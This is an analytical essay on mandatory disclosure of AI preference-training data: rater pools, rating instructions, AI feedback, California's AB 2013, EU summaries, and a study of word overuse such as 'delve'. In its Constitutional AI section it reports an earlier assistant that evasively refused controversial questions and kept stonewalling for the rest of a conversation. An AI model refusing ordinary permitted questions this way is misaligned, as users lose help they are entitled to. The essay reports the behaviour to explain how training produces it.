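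Safety, the other reason OpenAI gave in 2023, applies to only part of the information. Instructions for judging answers about weapons might show an attacker exactly where a model's refusals end, so a developer could sensibly redact those lines. An attacker seems unlikely to gain anything from learning how many raters there were or how the developer handled their disagreements.

These are reasons to withhold particular facts. Opponents of a disclosure duty also make broader arguments that would apply even if every fact were harmless to publish.

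### Judging a model by its behaviour

One argument for leaving disclosure to developers is that the public should care about what a model does, which regulators can test directly. In its filing on the action plan, *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asks for regulation "focused on specific applications, building upon existing sectoral rules". OpenAI's representative in California told lawmakers to concentrate on particular uses such as deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) said in comments to the White House science office that existing laws already address most harms from AI because they apply regardless of the technology used.

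None of these statements is about raters, but the same reasoning applies to them. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the advice is just as dangerous when the raters were a representative sample of the public. A tester can ask the chatbot medical questions and mark the answers without knowing anything about the raters. Information about the raters would be a poor substitute for this test, since the developer may have changed the model's behaviour afterwards with AI feedback or a new system prompt.

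This argument is strong where people broadly agree on what counts as a good answer, but much weaker for contested values. Suppose testers find that a model favours one side of the abortion debate in 60% of its answers. There is no agreed acceptable percentage, so the result alone doesn't settle whether anything has gone wrong. Many people's judgement would also depend on how the model acquired the lean. They would view the same 60% differently if it reflected a broad sample of the public than if the developer had asked its raters to favour that side.

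Advocates of disclosure can also point out that the tests aren't good enough to rely on this heavily. Wan and colleagues found that companies test their flagship models extensively but often publish too little about the method for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some companies let third parties assess a model before release. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a high score partly reflects material the model had already seen. These are reasons to improve testing, and a government could require better tests without requiring any disclosure about raters.

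Better tests would often still depend on rating instructions, because people judge the results. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced training on AI feedback from written principles, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare models for harmlessness and to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless. One model had been trained only to be helpful, and another to be both helpful and harmless. The paper says this instruction is why the two models' harmlessness scores did not differ more. A reader who saw only the scores could underestimate the effect of the harmlessness training. Anyone who relies on human-judged tests therefore needs the raters' instructions, even if they are not interested in how the developer trained the model.

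### Publishing a behaviour specification instead

A second argument is that developers already publish something more useful than preference data. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe in plain language how the companies want their models to behave. A member of the public can object to a passage in either document and compare that passage with the model's answers. Very few people could do the same with a file of thousands of preference judgements.

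RLHF typically used at least tens of thousands of human preference labels. Bai and colleagues argued in 2022 that such labels, even when developers share them, "do not shed much light on AI training objectives", because nobody can understand the combined effect of so many. They proposed writing the objectives down instead.

One method replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's. A model wrote two answers to a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. Researchers then asked a model, in a multiple-choice question, which answer better satisfied a written principle. Its choices became the preference data on harmlessness. People continued to judge helpfulness, and the reward model learned from both sets of judgements. Anyone could read the full list of roughly ten principles in a few minutes.

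The advocates reply that a specification states what the developer intends, while the raters' choices determine what training rewards. The same paper contains an example of the two differing. Anthropic had earlier tried to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but it often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues trace this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. Anthropic did not want an evasive assistant and developed the new method partly to eliminate this behaviour. A specification published with the earlier model would have said "helpful and harmless", and readers would not have learned from it that the raters were rewarding evasive answers.

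Users would have noticed the evasiveness without any disclosure, but they could not have known whether Anthropic wanted it. The example therefore supports publishing both a specification and a description of the raters, so that readers can tell whether a behavior is intended.

AI feedback only narrows this gap. When a model judges answers against written principles, the published text is much closer to the training signal than it is when hired raters interpret a few broad terms. But the model's reading of the principles still decides each comparison, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that automating supervision could obscure decisions. They also say they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way" for research purposes, and that a wider group of people should redevelop them. Someone who read only the finished list would not know how the researchers chose it.

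The objection that labels are unreadable applies only to publishing raw judgements for ordinary readers. Rating instructions and a short description of the rater pool would be as readable as a specification. Specialists can learn even from the raw judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, found systematic patterns of inconsistency in two preference datasets because they had the individual responses.

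Unlike a description of 3,000 raters, a specification gives the public a standard to hold the company to. If a model violates its specification, a critic can quote the sentence it violated. The specification would probably be the better choice for most readers if a law could require only one of the two documents, but a law could require both.

### The shrinking share of human judgement

Opponents can also argue that a disclosure duty focused on human raters would regulate a method already in decline. A model can compare answers far more cheaply than a person, and software can check a mathematical result or run code without a rater. If most of the training signal now comes from those sources, detailed rules about human raters would produce a lot of paperwork about a small part of training.

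There is good evidence that developers rely heavily on models to produce training data. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data for Astra. It adds that specialised models, some of them from third parties, may have generated examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. Smaller companies do this too. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists data "generated using synthetic distilled data" beside datasets that the company commissioned. (In distillation, one model learns from another's output.)

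None of this shows how much human judgement remains. OpenAI gives no proportions of human and synthetic data for Astra, and "synthetic data" can mean example answers written by a model as well as a model's choice between two answers. Lambert treats the balance as unknown. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* still describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The market for human-made data also appears strong. Wan and colleagues note that companies such as Turing and Mercor have entered it, and that Meta made a major deal for Scale AI. But some of that work may be experts writing tasks and example answers, as in OpenAI's example of office work, so it doesn't show that preference judgements make up as large a share as before.

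Even the exact percentage of judgements made by people would not show how much influence they have, because that depends on which judgements they make. Suppose people make 10% of all judgements and a model makes the other 90%. Suppose also that, on questions about political tone, 80% of the people prefer a blunt answer, while the model picks one only 40% of the time.

Models trained with the same overall share of human judgements can learn opposite habits, depending on which topics people judge. Suppose people supply 10% of the judgements, and on political tone they favour bluntness 80% of the time while the AI favours it 40% of the time. If human and AI judgements are mixed evenly across all topics, 44% of the records on political tone favour bluntness (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4). The reward model then scores blunt replies about 0.24 points below tactful ones (ln(0.44/0.56)) and steers the main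 model towards tact. If the developer instead leaves political tone to people and uses AI feedback for everything else, 80% of the relevant records favour bluntness. The reward model then scores blunt replies about 1.39 points above tactful ones (ln(0.8/0.2)) and steers the main model towards bluntness.

Developers have divided preference judgements between people and models by topic before. In Constitutional AI, models made all the judgements about harmlessness and people made all those about helpfulness. The method also started with an assistant already trained on human ratings of helpfulness. A developer using this method could truthfully say that it used no human labels for harm, even though human preferences had helped to shape the assistant.

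The decline of human feedback therefore weakens the case for a disclosure rule limited to paid raters, but not for one that also covers AI feedback. A developer that now gets only a trivial share of its preference judgements from humans could make this argument far more convincing by publishing that share.

### The burden on small firms

Perhaps the most practical objection to mandatory disclosure is the cost of compliance. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that compliance costs are a barrier to entry, particularly for smaller firms that cannot easily absorb the fixed cost of legal review and documentation. In *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault writes that disclosure laws punish inaccurate or incomplete statements, so companies must spend heavily to avoid mistakes. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers, while a startup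 may not even have a general counsel. Different rules in 50 states would multiply the work. Perault predicts that the market will become more concentrated as startups divert money from their products to compliance.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups and would benefit from lighter rules for them, so it isn't a neutral judge of how large the burden is. But the basic economics are sound, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a disclosure report cost a hypothetical $200,000 a year to prepare, it would take 2% of the revenue of a company earning $10 million, but only 0.001% of the revenue of one earning $20 billion.

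The usual answer is a size threshold. Anthropic suggests, as examples, covering developers with annual revenue of around $100 million, or with around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The hypothetical report would cost a developer with $100 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue. The spending test would cover a heavily funded laboratory with nothing on sale yet. Even without a threshold, a duty limited to frontier developers would exclude most startups, because few can afford to train a frontier model.

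Anthropic has its own interest in this proposal. The duty it proposes closely resembles what it already does voluntarily and leaves out the data practices on which it scored poorly in the transparency index. That is a reason to look carefully at what the proposal covers, but it isn't an argument against a threshold.

A threshold would not spare small firms completely. A large developer would need facts about raters from its data vendors, some of which may be small, and would probably require the vendors by contract to report them. Perault would exempt startups that adapt someone else's model from reporting on the original model, because they are not well placed to know how its developer trained it. He would ask them only for facts they have. Advocates of a disclosure duty could accept this and still call for a startup above the threshold to describe any raters it hired itself.

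Experience so far suggests that a modest disclosure duty need not be a heavy burden. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's account of the first filings, calls OpenAI's disclosure a short summary that touches on each of the 12 required categories. Inflection AI, a far smaller company, also filed one. However, these documents took little effort partly because they contain so little, and a report on several versions of rating instructions and the handling of disagreements would take more. Better evidence comes from the transparency index, where Writer and AI21 Labs scored at least 25 points higher than Google and Amazon, both much larger companies. But Writer and AI21 Labs chose to make that effort, which is different from having to make it under threat of penalties.

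Perault would accept some mandates. He suggests that developers of base models, which other companies can adapt, should publish a short fact sheet. It would give the model's release date, the cutoff date of its training data, the languages it supports, its scores on standard benchmarks, and the location of the company's headquarters, with links to its terms of service. He argues that these facts are useful, cheap to produce and uncontroversial enough to survive a free-speech challenge in court.

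The fact sheet would reveal almost nothing about preference data. Benchmark scores, for example, may hardly depend on it. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI found that the model did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after RLHF, even though RLHF changed how it behaved towards users. This is one result from 2023, and other benchmarks may be more sensitive, but it suggests that exam-style scores are a poor guide to whose preferences a model learned.

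Perault includes the developer's headquarters because, he writes, some people might prefer a model from their own country, or one "more likely to reflect their cultural preferences". So he accepts that users may reasonably want to know whose culture has shaped a model. But the location of the headquarters can badly mislead them about this. OpenAI is American, but many of InstructGPT's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi. Listing the countries where raters live would serve Perault's purpose better, and for a developer that already keeps such records, it would add only a line to the sheet.

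### Whether developers would disclose more by themselves

Perault hopes that companies will compete to offer the most helpful disclosures once a low legal minimum is in place. He suggests, for example, that other companies might imitate or try to improve on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the company's safety and security practices. If this happened, voluntary disclosure would let companies change the format as their methods changed, and they wouldn't have to report facts merely because an outdated form required them.

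The record on data practices gives little support to this hope. Among the six companies scored in the transparency index in 2023, 2024 and 2025, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025, although changes to the indicators make the comparison imperfect. Even AI21 Labs, whose total score rose from 25 to 66 between 2023 and 2025, stopped publishing figures for computing power and energy use that it had disclosed in 2024. Wan and colleagues found that the five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, all finished in the middle of the ranking. They infer that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. For many of the most opaque topics, they do not expect market forces to bring improvement.

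Customers can press some developers to disclose more. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than those selling to consumers, and the top three all sold mainly to businesses. A business customer can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers, but someone using a free chatbot has no such leverage. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to be weakest for consumer products, where most people encounter a model's values.

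Anthropic has argued against relying on voluntary promises about safety practices. It said in 2025 that a law would prevent companies from withdrawing disclosures as their models became more powerful. After California passed SB 53, which turned some voluntary safety disclosures into legal duties, Anthropic welcomed that companies could no longer let those commitments be "abandoned quietly" as competition intensified. The same pressures apply to preference data, and no law obliged Meta to explain why it stopped publishing its data instructions.

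## The case that disclosure rules would achieve little

A law could make Meta publish its data instructions again. It is less certain that readers would understand Meta's models any better as a result, or that Meta would change how it trains them. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that current rules on training data often fall short of what their supporters want. They are not defending secrecy. Klyman also worked on the transparency index and Bommasani on the California report, and the paper ends with advice on writing better rules. They identify three gaps:

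- **The specification gap** lies between a rule's aims and the facts it makes companies disclose.
- **The enforcement gap** lies between what companies must disclose on paper and what anyone can make them disclose accurately.
- **The impact gap** lies between accurate disclosure and any change in what companies do or what the public understands.

Under a disclosure rule, a developer could publish accurate information that nobody needs, give false answers to the questions that matter, or answer those questions truthfully without changing how it collects preference data.

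### Which facts would serve which aims

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by how close they bring an outsider to the data. At the first level, the developer only describes the data. Some of the description is dataset information, such as size, sources, cleaning, and whether the data include personal or copyrighted material. The rest is supply-chain information about how the data came to exist, such as who collected them, whether people consented, and under what licence. It also covers vendors, contracts and data workers, including who labelled the data and what they earned.

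At the second level, outsiders get access to the data themselves. Membership access lets someone check whether a particular document is in the training data. Subset access provides a sample, or the instructions that produced a dataset, and full access provides everything.

For most first-level items, Shen and colleagues cite an existing law that requires their disclosure, such as California's AB 2013 or the EU's data protection regulation. They cite no such law for vendors, contracts or data workers. Their list doesn't include rating instructions, which could count as a fact about data collection or as a form of subset access.

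They then match each aim of transparency, such as protecting copyright, to the least disclosure that would achieve it and to the people who could verify it. The table does the same for preference data.

| Aim | Facts that would serve it | Level | Who could check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn whether the developer asked raters for a slant | Every version of the rating instructions, including the vendor's | Supply chain | Raters who worked from them |
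| Learn whether the rater pool represents the public | Raters' backgrounds and a random sample of their judgements | Supply chain and subset access | An auditor with the vendor's records |
| Learn whether discarding judgements changed the result | The judgements before and after discarding | Full access | An auditor with both sets |
| Learn how much of the judging a model did | The share of AI feedback on each topic, and the principles applied | Dataset information | An auditor with the training records |
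| Choose a product whose raters earn fair pay | Pay in each country and the vendors' names | Supply chain | Raters and vendors, but not customers |

A short public description of the raters would not fully achieve any of these aims. Shen and colleagues conclude that people need a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether data are representative, and current laws do not require developers to provide either.

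Even a complete description of the pool could mislead, because a developer can give some judgements more weight than others in training. In the earlier example, 80% of one group and 30% of another preferred the blunt answer. The first group supplied four-fifths of the judgements, so the blunt answer came out about 0.85 points ahead. If the developer counted each judgement from the smaller group four times, the groups would have equal influence. The weighted share favouring bluntness would fall from 70% to 55%, and the gap would shrink to about 0.20 points (ln(0.55/0.45)). A reader who knew only the makeup of the pool would expect a much blunter model. Shen and colleagues point out that no current transparency rule covers this kind of choice in the training algorithm.

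The table gives more reason for optimism about rating instructions. Nobody can query a model to find out whether its developer reported raters' pay truthfully, so Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend on complaints from workers, vendors or customers. Complaints are a weak safeguard for most training data, because few people know which web pages a company copied. But hundreds of raters may have read the same instructions, and any who noticed that a developer had published a doctored version could report it, unless confidentiality agreements kept them quiet.

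### What happened with food labels

Supporters of AI transparency often want a "nutrition label" for models. Shen and colleagues think the comparison is apt because American food labels look authoritative, but the government rarely checks them.

The evidence for this argument comes largely from a 2015 article by Lisa Heinzerling on US food labels. In random samples taken in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. American consumers cannot sue over such labels under federal law, but competitors can. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own health claims.

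The 48% figure is better evidence about the limits of regulators than about the value of labels. It covers only two vitamins, so it does not show that half of all labels were wrong about calories or fat, or that shoppers knew less than they had without labels. But the FDA employs many scientists and can test products in a laboratory, and it still could not keep up with checking labels. A regulator checking claims about raters would have fewer experts and no comparable product to test.

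Companies can comply with a disclosure rule without helping the people it is meant to protect. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, the Associated Press reported in 2022 that more foods contained it. A bakery that can't guarantee a loaf is free of stray seeds takes less risk by adding sesame and declaring it. The labels were accurate, but people with a sesame allergy had fewer foods to choose from.

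A rule requiring developers to disclose how they use human raters could lead to changes that its drafters didn't want. A developer that had to publish its written instructions might give raters the sensitive parts in a video call, or in a chat room like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Another might state that its raters "may include" people from any of 60 countries, which would protect it from a charge of omission but tell readers almost nothing. A third might replace the raters with AI feedback.

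Shen and colleagues give two further reasons why accurate disclosure may change little. Readers may not understand the disclosures, just as 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm Americans taking out home loans. Customers may also have no alternative if every developer follows the same practice.

The second reason probably applies less to preference data than to the text that models are first trained on. Shen and colleagues write that developers take in as much of the internet as they can for this first stage, but differ more in how they pursue safety and match people's preferences. A customer who disliked one company's rating instructions might therefore find another company with different ones. But few customers will read rating instructions. Shen and colleagues would design disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can explain them to everyone else.

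It may also be impossible to know in advance who will need a fact. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, compares training data to an ingredient that scientists later find to be toxic. The public can recognise the danger only if the company has listed the ingredient. This is a fair reply to the objection that nobody reads disclosures now, but it supports keeping precise records more than publishing vague summaries, which will be no more informative in ten years.

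### What California and the European Union require

AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites before they release a system, or a substantial modification of one, to Californians. It also covers systems released since 2022. Goodwin reads the law as covering changes made through fine-tuning, which would include most preference training.

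The documentation must contain a "high-level summary" with twelve items, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
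7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
10. when the data were collected
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether it used synthetic data

For labelled data, the fourth item requires disclosure of "the types of labels used". A developer could satisfy it by writing "comparisons between two answers", without saying who made the comparisons or what instructions they were given. The first item might be read as requiring the names of data vendors, since vendors are a source of preference data, but the leading developers have answered it with broad categories.

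Shen and colleagues trace this vagueness to the bill's passage through the legislature. An Assembly committee supported the bill, arguing that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data had trained a product. Industry groups objected that its terms were unclear and that it put trade secrets at risk. Amendments then changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary", and exact numbers of data points to general ranges. These changes removed much of the information, although consumers' need for it remained the justification for the law.

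The EU requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the standard form. Providers must describe the types and quantity of their data, then report on public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. The last part covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights.

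The template has no separate heading for human preference judgements. A provider can mention them under private datasets, user data or other sources. The provider must name any commercially available models it used to generate synthetic data, but the template has no field for the companies that supplied human judgements.

Preference data hardly affect a provider's answer to the question about quantity. The provider reports the amount of text in one of three bands, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each would total a billion tokens, or 0.01% of 10 trillion. A form designed around volume therefore reveals little about data that are small in quantity but have a large effect on how a model behaves.

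### What developers have posted

OpenAI posted one California statement for all its systems. The statement's only mention of raters is a clause on human trainers that also appears in the o3 system card, and it refers readers to the system cards for more. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the information on types and quantities of data applies to all later releases of the model. Readers could not tell from this summary whether a later release involved new raters or new instructions.

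According to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Anthropic's California statement lists "human preference data" as one of four types of data, alongside text, images, and safety and adversarial data. It also mentions "data labeling services", from which Anthropic collects data continuously. Readers therefore learn that Anthropic uses preference data and buys labelling, but not who does the work or what instructions they follow.

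Google's statement covers its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini. Shen and colleagues call it brief and vague, though they note that Google admits its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain consumer or personal information. The statement's breadth also makes it less useful for learning about raters, because a company could use quite different raters for an advertising tool and a chatbot.

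xAI has posted a California statement too, while suing to overturn the law in a case that was still running in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*. In its EU filing, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company refers to "data from users and contractors". Under other sources, it writes that "xAI and third parties create data" on a diverse set of domains to improve its models.

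OpenAI's and xAI's EU summaries share some of their wording. Both describe the data as multilingual, with "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages", and the rest of that sentence is also identical. Both say that vendors or third parties create data to help their models "improve on a wide variety of tasks". Whatever the reason for the overlap, the shared wording does not help readers tell the models apart.

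Johnston's criticism of the California statements is the most detailed. He ran Anthropic's document through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which classified all of it as AI-generated. The file's title still included the word "DRAFT". A company can use AI to write an accurate document, so his examples of the content matter more. Anthropic gave the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", although Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. For the dates of data collection, it referred readers to its system cards, but Johnston found no such dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. It also wrote that its data may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present", which doesn't tell readers whether the data includes any. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's statement may be the best of its peer group, and he finds those of OpenAI and xAI similarly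 vague.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades developers' public summaries of training content from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) sets out the method. In the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and Grok 4.5 a C for both. Pleias, a small French developer, has an A+ for both on one of its summaries.

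The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* reports that OpenAI followed the template's structure but lost points mainly for giving general answers where the template encourages detail. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for the most relevant domain names. OpenAI and xAI answered with categories such as academic repositories and community sites.

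The companies gave general answers even to the specific question about crawling, and they could do the same if asked about "the composition of the rater pool". The fact that the existing laws omit raters is weak evidence against a disclosure duty written for preference data, since neither law was meant to reveal whose values a model learned.

### Whether enforcement makes a difference

The penalties under the two laws differ greatly. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it and doesn't provide for audits. Shen and colleagues expect California's attorney general to rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. In Europe, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a hypothetical company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million. California would need to prove 240,000 violations to reach that sum, and the number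 of violations would depend on how a court counted them.

Californians can also bring their own lawsuits, but they must show that the failure to disclose cost them money. They can win restitution or an order to comply, but not civil penalties. Someone who objects that a chatbot reflects the politics of a few hundred unknown raters would struggle to show a financial loss. A developer that discloses fully, however, gives copyright holders and others material for larger lawsuits. Shen and colleagues think a company might rationally prefer to break the disclosure law.

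Europe's experience suggests that enforceable penalties do affect whether companies publish. The duty to publish summaries of training content began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began on 2 August. By 7 August the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries across all providers, and its running list later reached 80.

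Companies may have needed time to prepare, and the lab also got better at finding documents that it describes as very hard to locate. For example, OpenAI linked its summaries from a general help page. Even so, the approaching fines very likely played a part.

So far, the fines under the European rule have done more to get developers to publish summaries than to make those summaries specific. The newer summaries from the leading developers still earn mostly Cs and Ds, and in a preliminary count, the AI Accountability Lab lists 46 models that it believes should have a summary but don't. The EU's AI Office has only begun to investigate, so the quality may improve.

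### A disclosure duty that appears to have worked

Medical research offers a more hopeful precedent. In 2000, the United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register in which researchers state in advance what a trial will measure. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later.

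Registration could produce such a drop by preventing researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a useless drug is tested on ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant effect by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the researchers must name one outcome beforehand, their chance of a lucky result on it is 5%.

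The fall from 57% to 8% is too large to dismiss as chance, but it does not prove that registration caused it. Kaplan and Irvin compared an earlier period with a later one, and other things changed in between. Ordinary heart care improved, for example, which left new treatments less room to show a benefit. Researchers may also have found the easiest gains first. The trials came from one funder and one field of medicine. Registration probably contributed to the fall, but these figures do not show how much.

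Trial registration still differs from AB 2013 in that researchers must name one specific item, the trial's main outcome, which a "high-level summary" could not replace. They commit to it before they know which answer would suit them. Journal reviewers and rival scientists can compare the registered outcome with the published one in a few minutes, and they have professional reasons to object if the two differ. Patients benefit from these checks without consulting the register themselves.

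A similar duty for preference data would require developers to file, before collection starts, the rating instructions, the intended makeup of the rater pool and the rules for discarding judgements. The discard rules seem the most valuable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters can reverse majority verdicts, so a developer that chose its filter after collection could pick one that gave the result it wanted, just as a researcher who measures ten outcomes can choose which to report.

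A single advance filing would suit preference data imperfectly. Developers and vendors revise the instructions from batch to batch, as Lambert describes, so the filing would soon be out of date. A dated record of each version, with the reason for every change, would work better. It would also reduce vagueness, because developers have less room for evasion when they must disclose the exact text raters received than when they are asked to describe it.

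Compliance would be harder to check than in medicine, where anyone can compare a trial's registration with the published paper. To check whether a developer followed its rules for discarding preference judgements, an outsider would need the judgements themselves, which are on the developer's computers.

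## Can outsiders trace a model's values without being told who rated it?

The attribution argument rests on the assumption that outsiders can't trace a model's behaviour to the raters and instructions behind it. If they can, a disclosure duty would mostly save them time. Vocabulary is a convenient way to test the assumption because anyone can count the words in a model's answers. A preference for the word "delve" isn't a moral value, but a model could learn it from raters in the same way as caution or bluntness.

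### The overuse of "delve"

By spring 2024, "delve" was appearing in articles on the medical research site PubMed ten to 100 times as often as a few years earlier. Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, reported this with an explanation from Alex Hern of *The Guardian*. Companies like OpenAI often outsource annotation to countries such as Nigeria, where many people speak excellent English and wages are low. Formal Nigerian English has a slightly different vocabulary from American English. If Nigerian raters favoured answers that sounded like good formal English to them, training would have shifted ChatGPT towards their vocabulary.

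Others soon treated this guess as fact. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) quotes a LinkedIn post in which a University of Utah professor discussed ChatGPT's "large pool of Nigerian annotators" and told readers they now knew where "delve" came from.

Ugwuanyi compared the guess with a corpus of online news. From 2018 to 2022, "delve into" appeared 1.47 to 1.69 times per million words, and in 2023 it jumped to 4.68. Malaysia, Hong Kong and India were among the top users, but Nigeria and Ghana were not. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had already looked at 21 words that ChatGPT overuses in scientific writing. They found no sign that any national variety of English particularly favoured them.

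These checks weaken the Nigerian explanation but don't rule it out. Hern was writing about business English, which may differ from the language of news. Most of the national samples that Juzek and Ward used contain only about a million words, so a phrase as rare as "delve into" would appear once or twice in each. The news figures also don't rule out that Asian raters, who made up much of InstructGPT's rater pool, were responsible.

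Mistaken guesses about raters can hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it, and his post received more than 17 million views. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school, and some feared that teachers abroad would accuse African students of cheating. Graham didn't mention raters, but Hern's theory, published nine days later, gave people another reason to associate African English with machines.

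### Imitating a process that developers keep secret

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether preference training could cause this kind of overuse. They began with two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before preference training (Base) and one from after (Instruct). They cut 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 in half, gave each version the first halves, and had it write the rest. Each version produced just over two million words.

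"Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

The percentages are unreliable for rare words, since 0.6 per million in a text of this length is only one or two occurrences. The list also includes "radar", probably because a few of the abstracts happened to be about radar. Meta had also made other changes between the two versions, such as training Instruct to follow instructions and adding safety measures. Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that these changes cause word overuse, so they consider preference training the most plausible source. They could make the comparison only because Meta had released both versions, which no other major developer had done at the time.

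Juzek and Ward next tested whether raters prefer these words. Developers had not disclosed how they collected raters' judgements, so the researchers had to imitate the process. They recruited 400 people online from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, because technology companies often recruit raters there. About 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia.

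Juzek and Ward had Llama Instruct write many versions of the same abstracts from the same keywords. They scored each version by how much more often Instruct used its words than Llama Base did, adding up the percentage increase for every word in the text and dividing the total by 1,000. They then chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with one high-scoring version (average 7.2) and one low-scoring version (average 1.7). Participants saw each pair side by side and chose the version they preferred.

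Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest supplied 4,039 usable ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the version with more of the suspect words. A chi-square test comparing this result with an even split gave a p-value below 0.01.

That test overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, when only 213 people made them. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between texts. It again gives an estimate of 52.4%, which they report as highly significant, with a z-score of 33.2. But that z-score compares the estimate with zero instead of 50%, the result expected if raters had no preference. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points (52.4/33.2), so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The 95% confidence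 interval, roughly 49% to 56%, includes 50%.

The word "nuanced" rose in frequency more than any other, and a single use adds 8.3 points to a text's score. Yet participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it did not. Juzek and Ward suspect that the word stood out and put people off, but they say this needs more data.

### Why a small preference is hard to trace

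If the preference is real, preference training could turn it into a very noticeable habit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.096 points (ln(0.524/0.476)). Developers commonly train the main model to earn high scores while penalising it for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal outcome of this training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by:

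exp(score gap/β)

The odds rise by a factor of 2.6 when β is 0.1 and by a factor of about 120 when β is 0.02. Real training won't match the ideal exactly, but a model can end up with a much stronger habit than any of its raters had.

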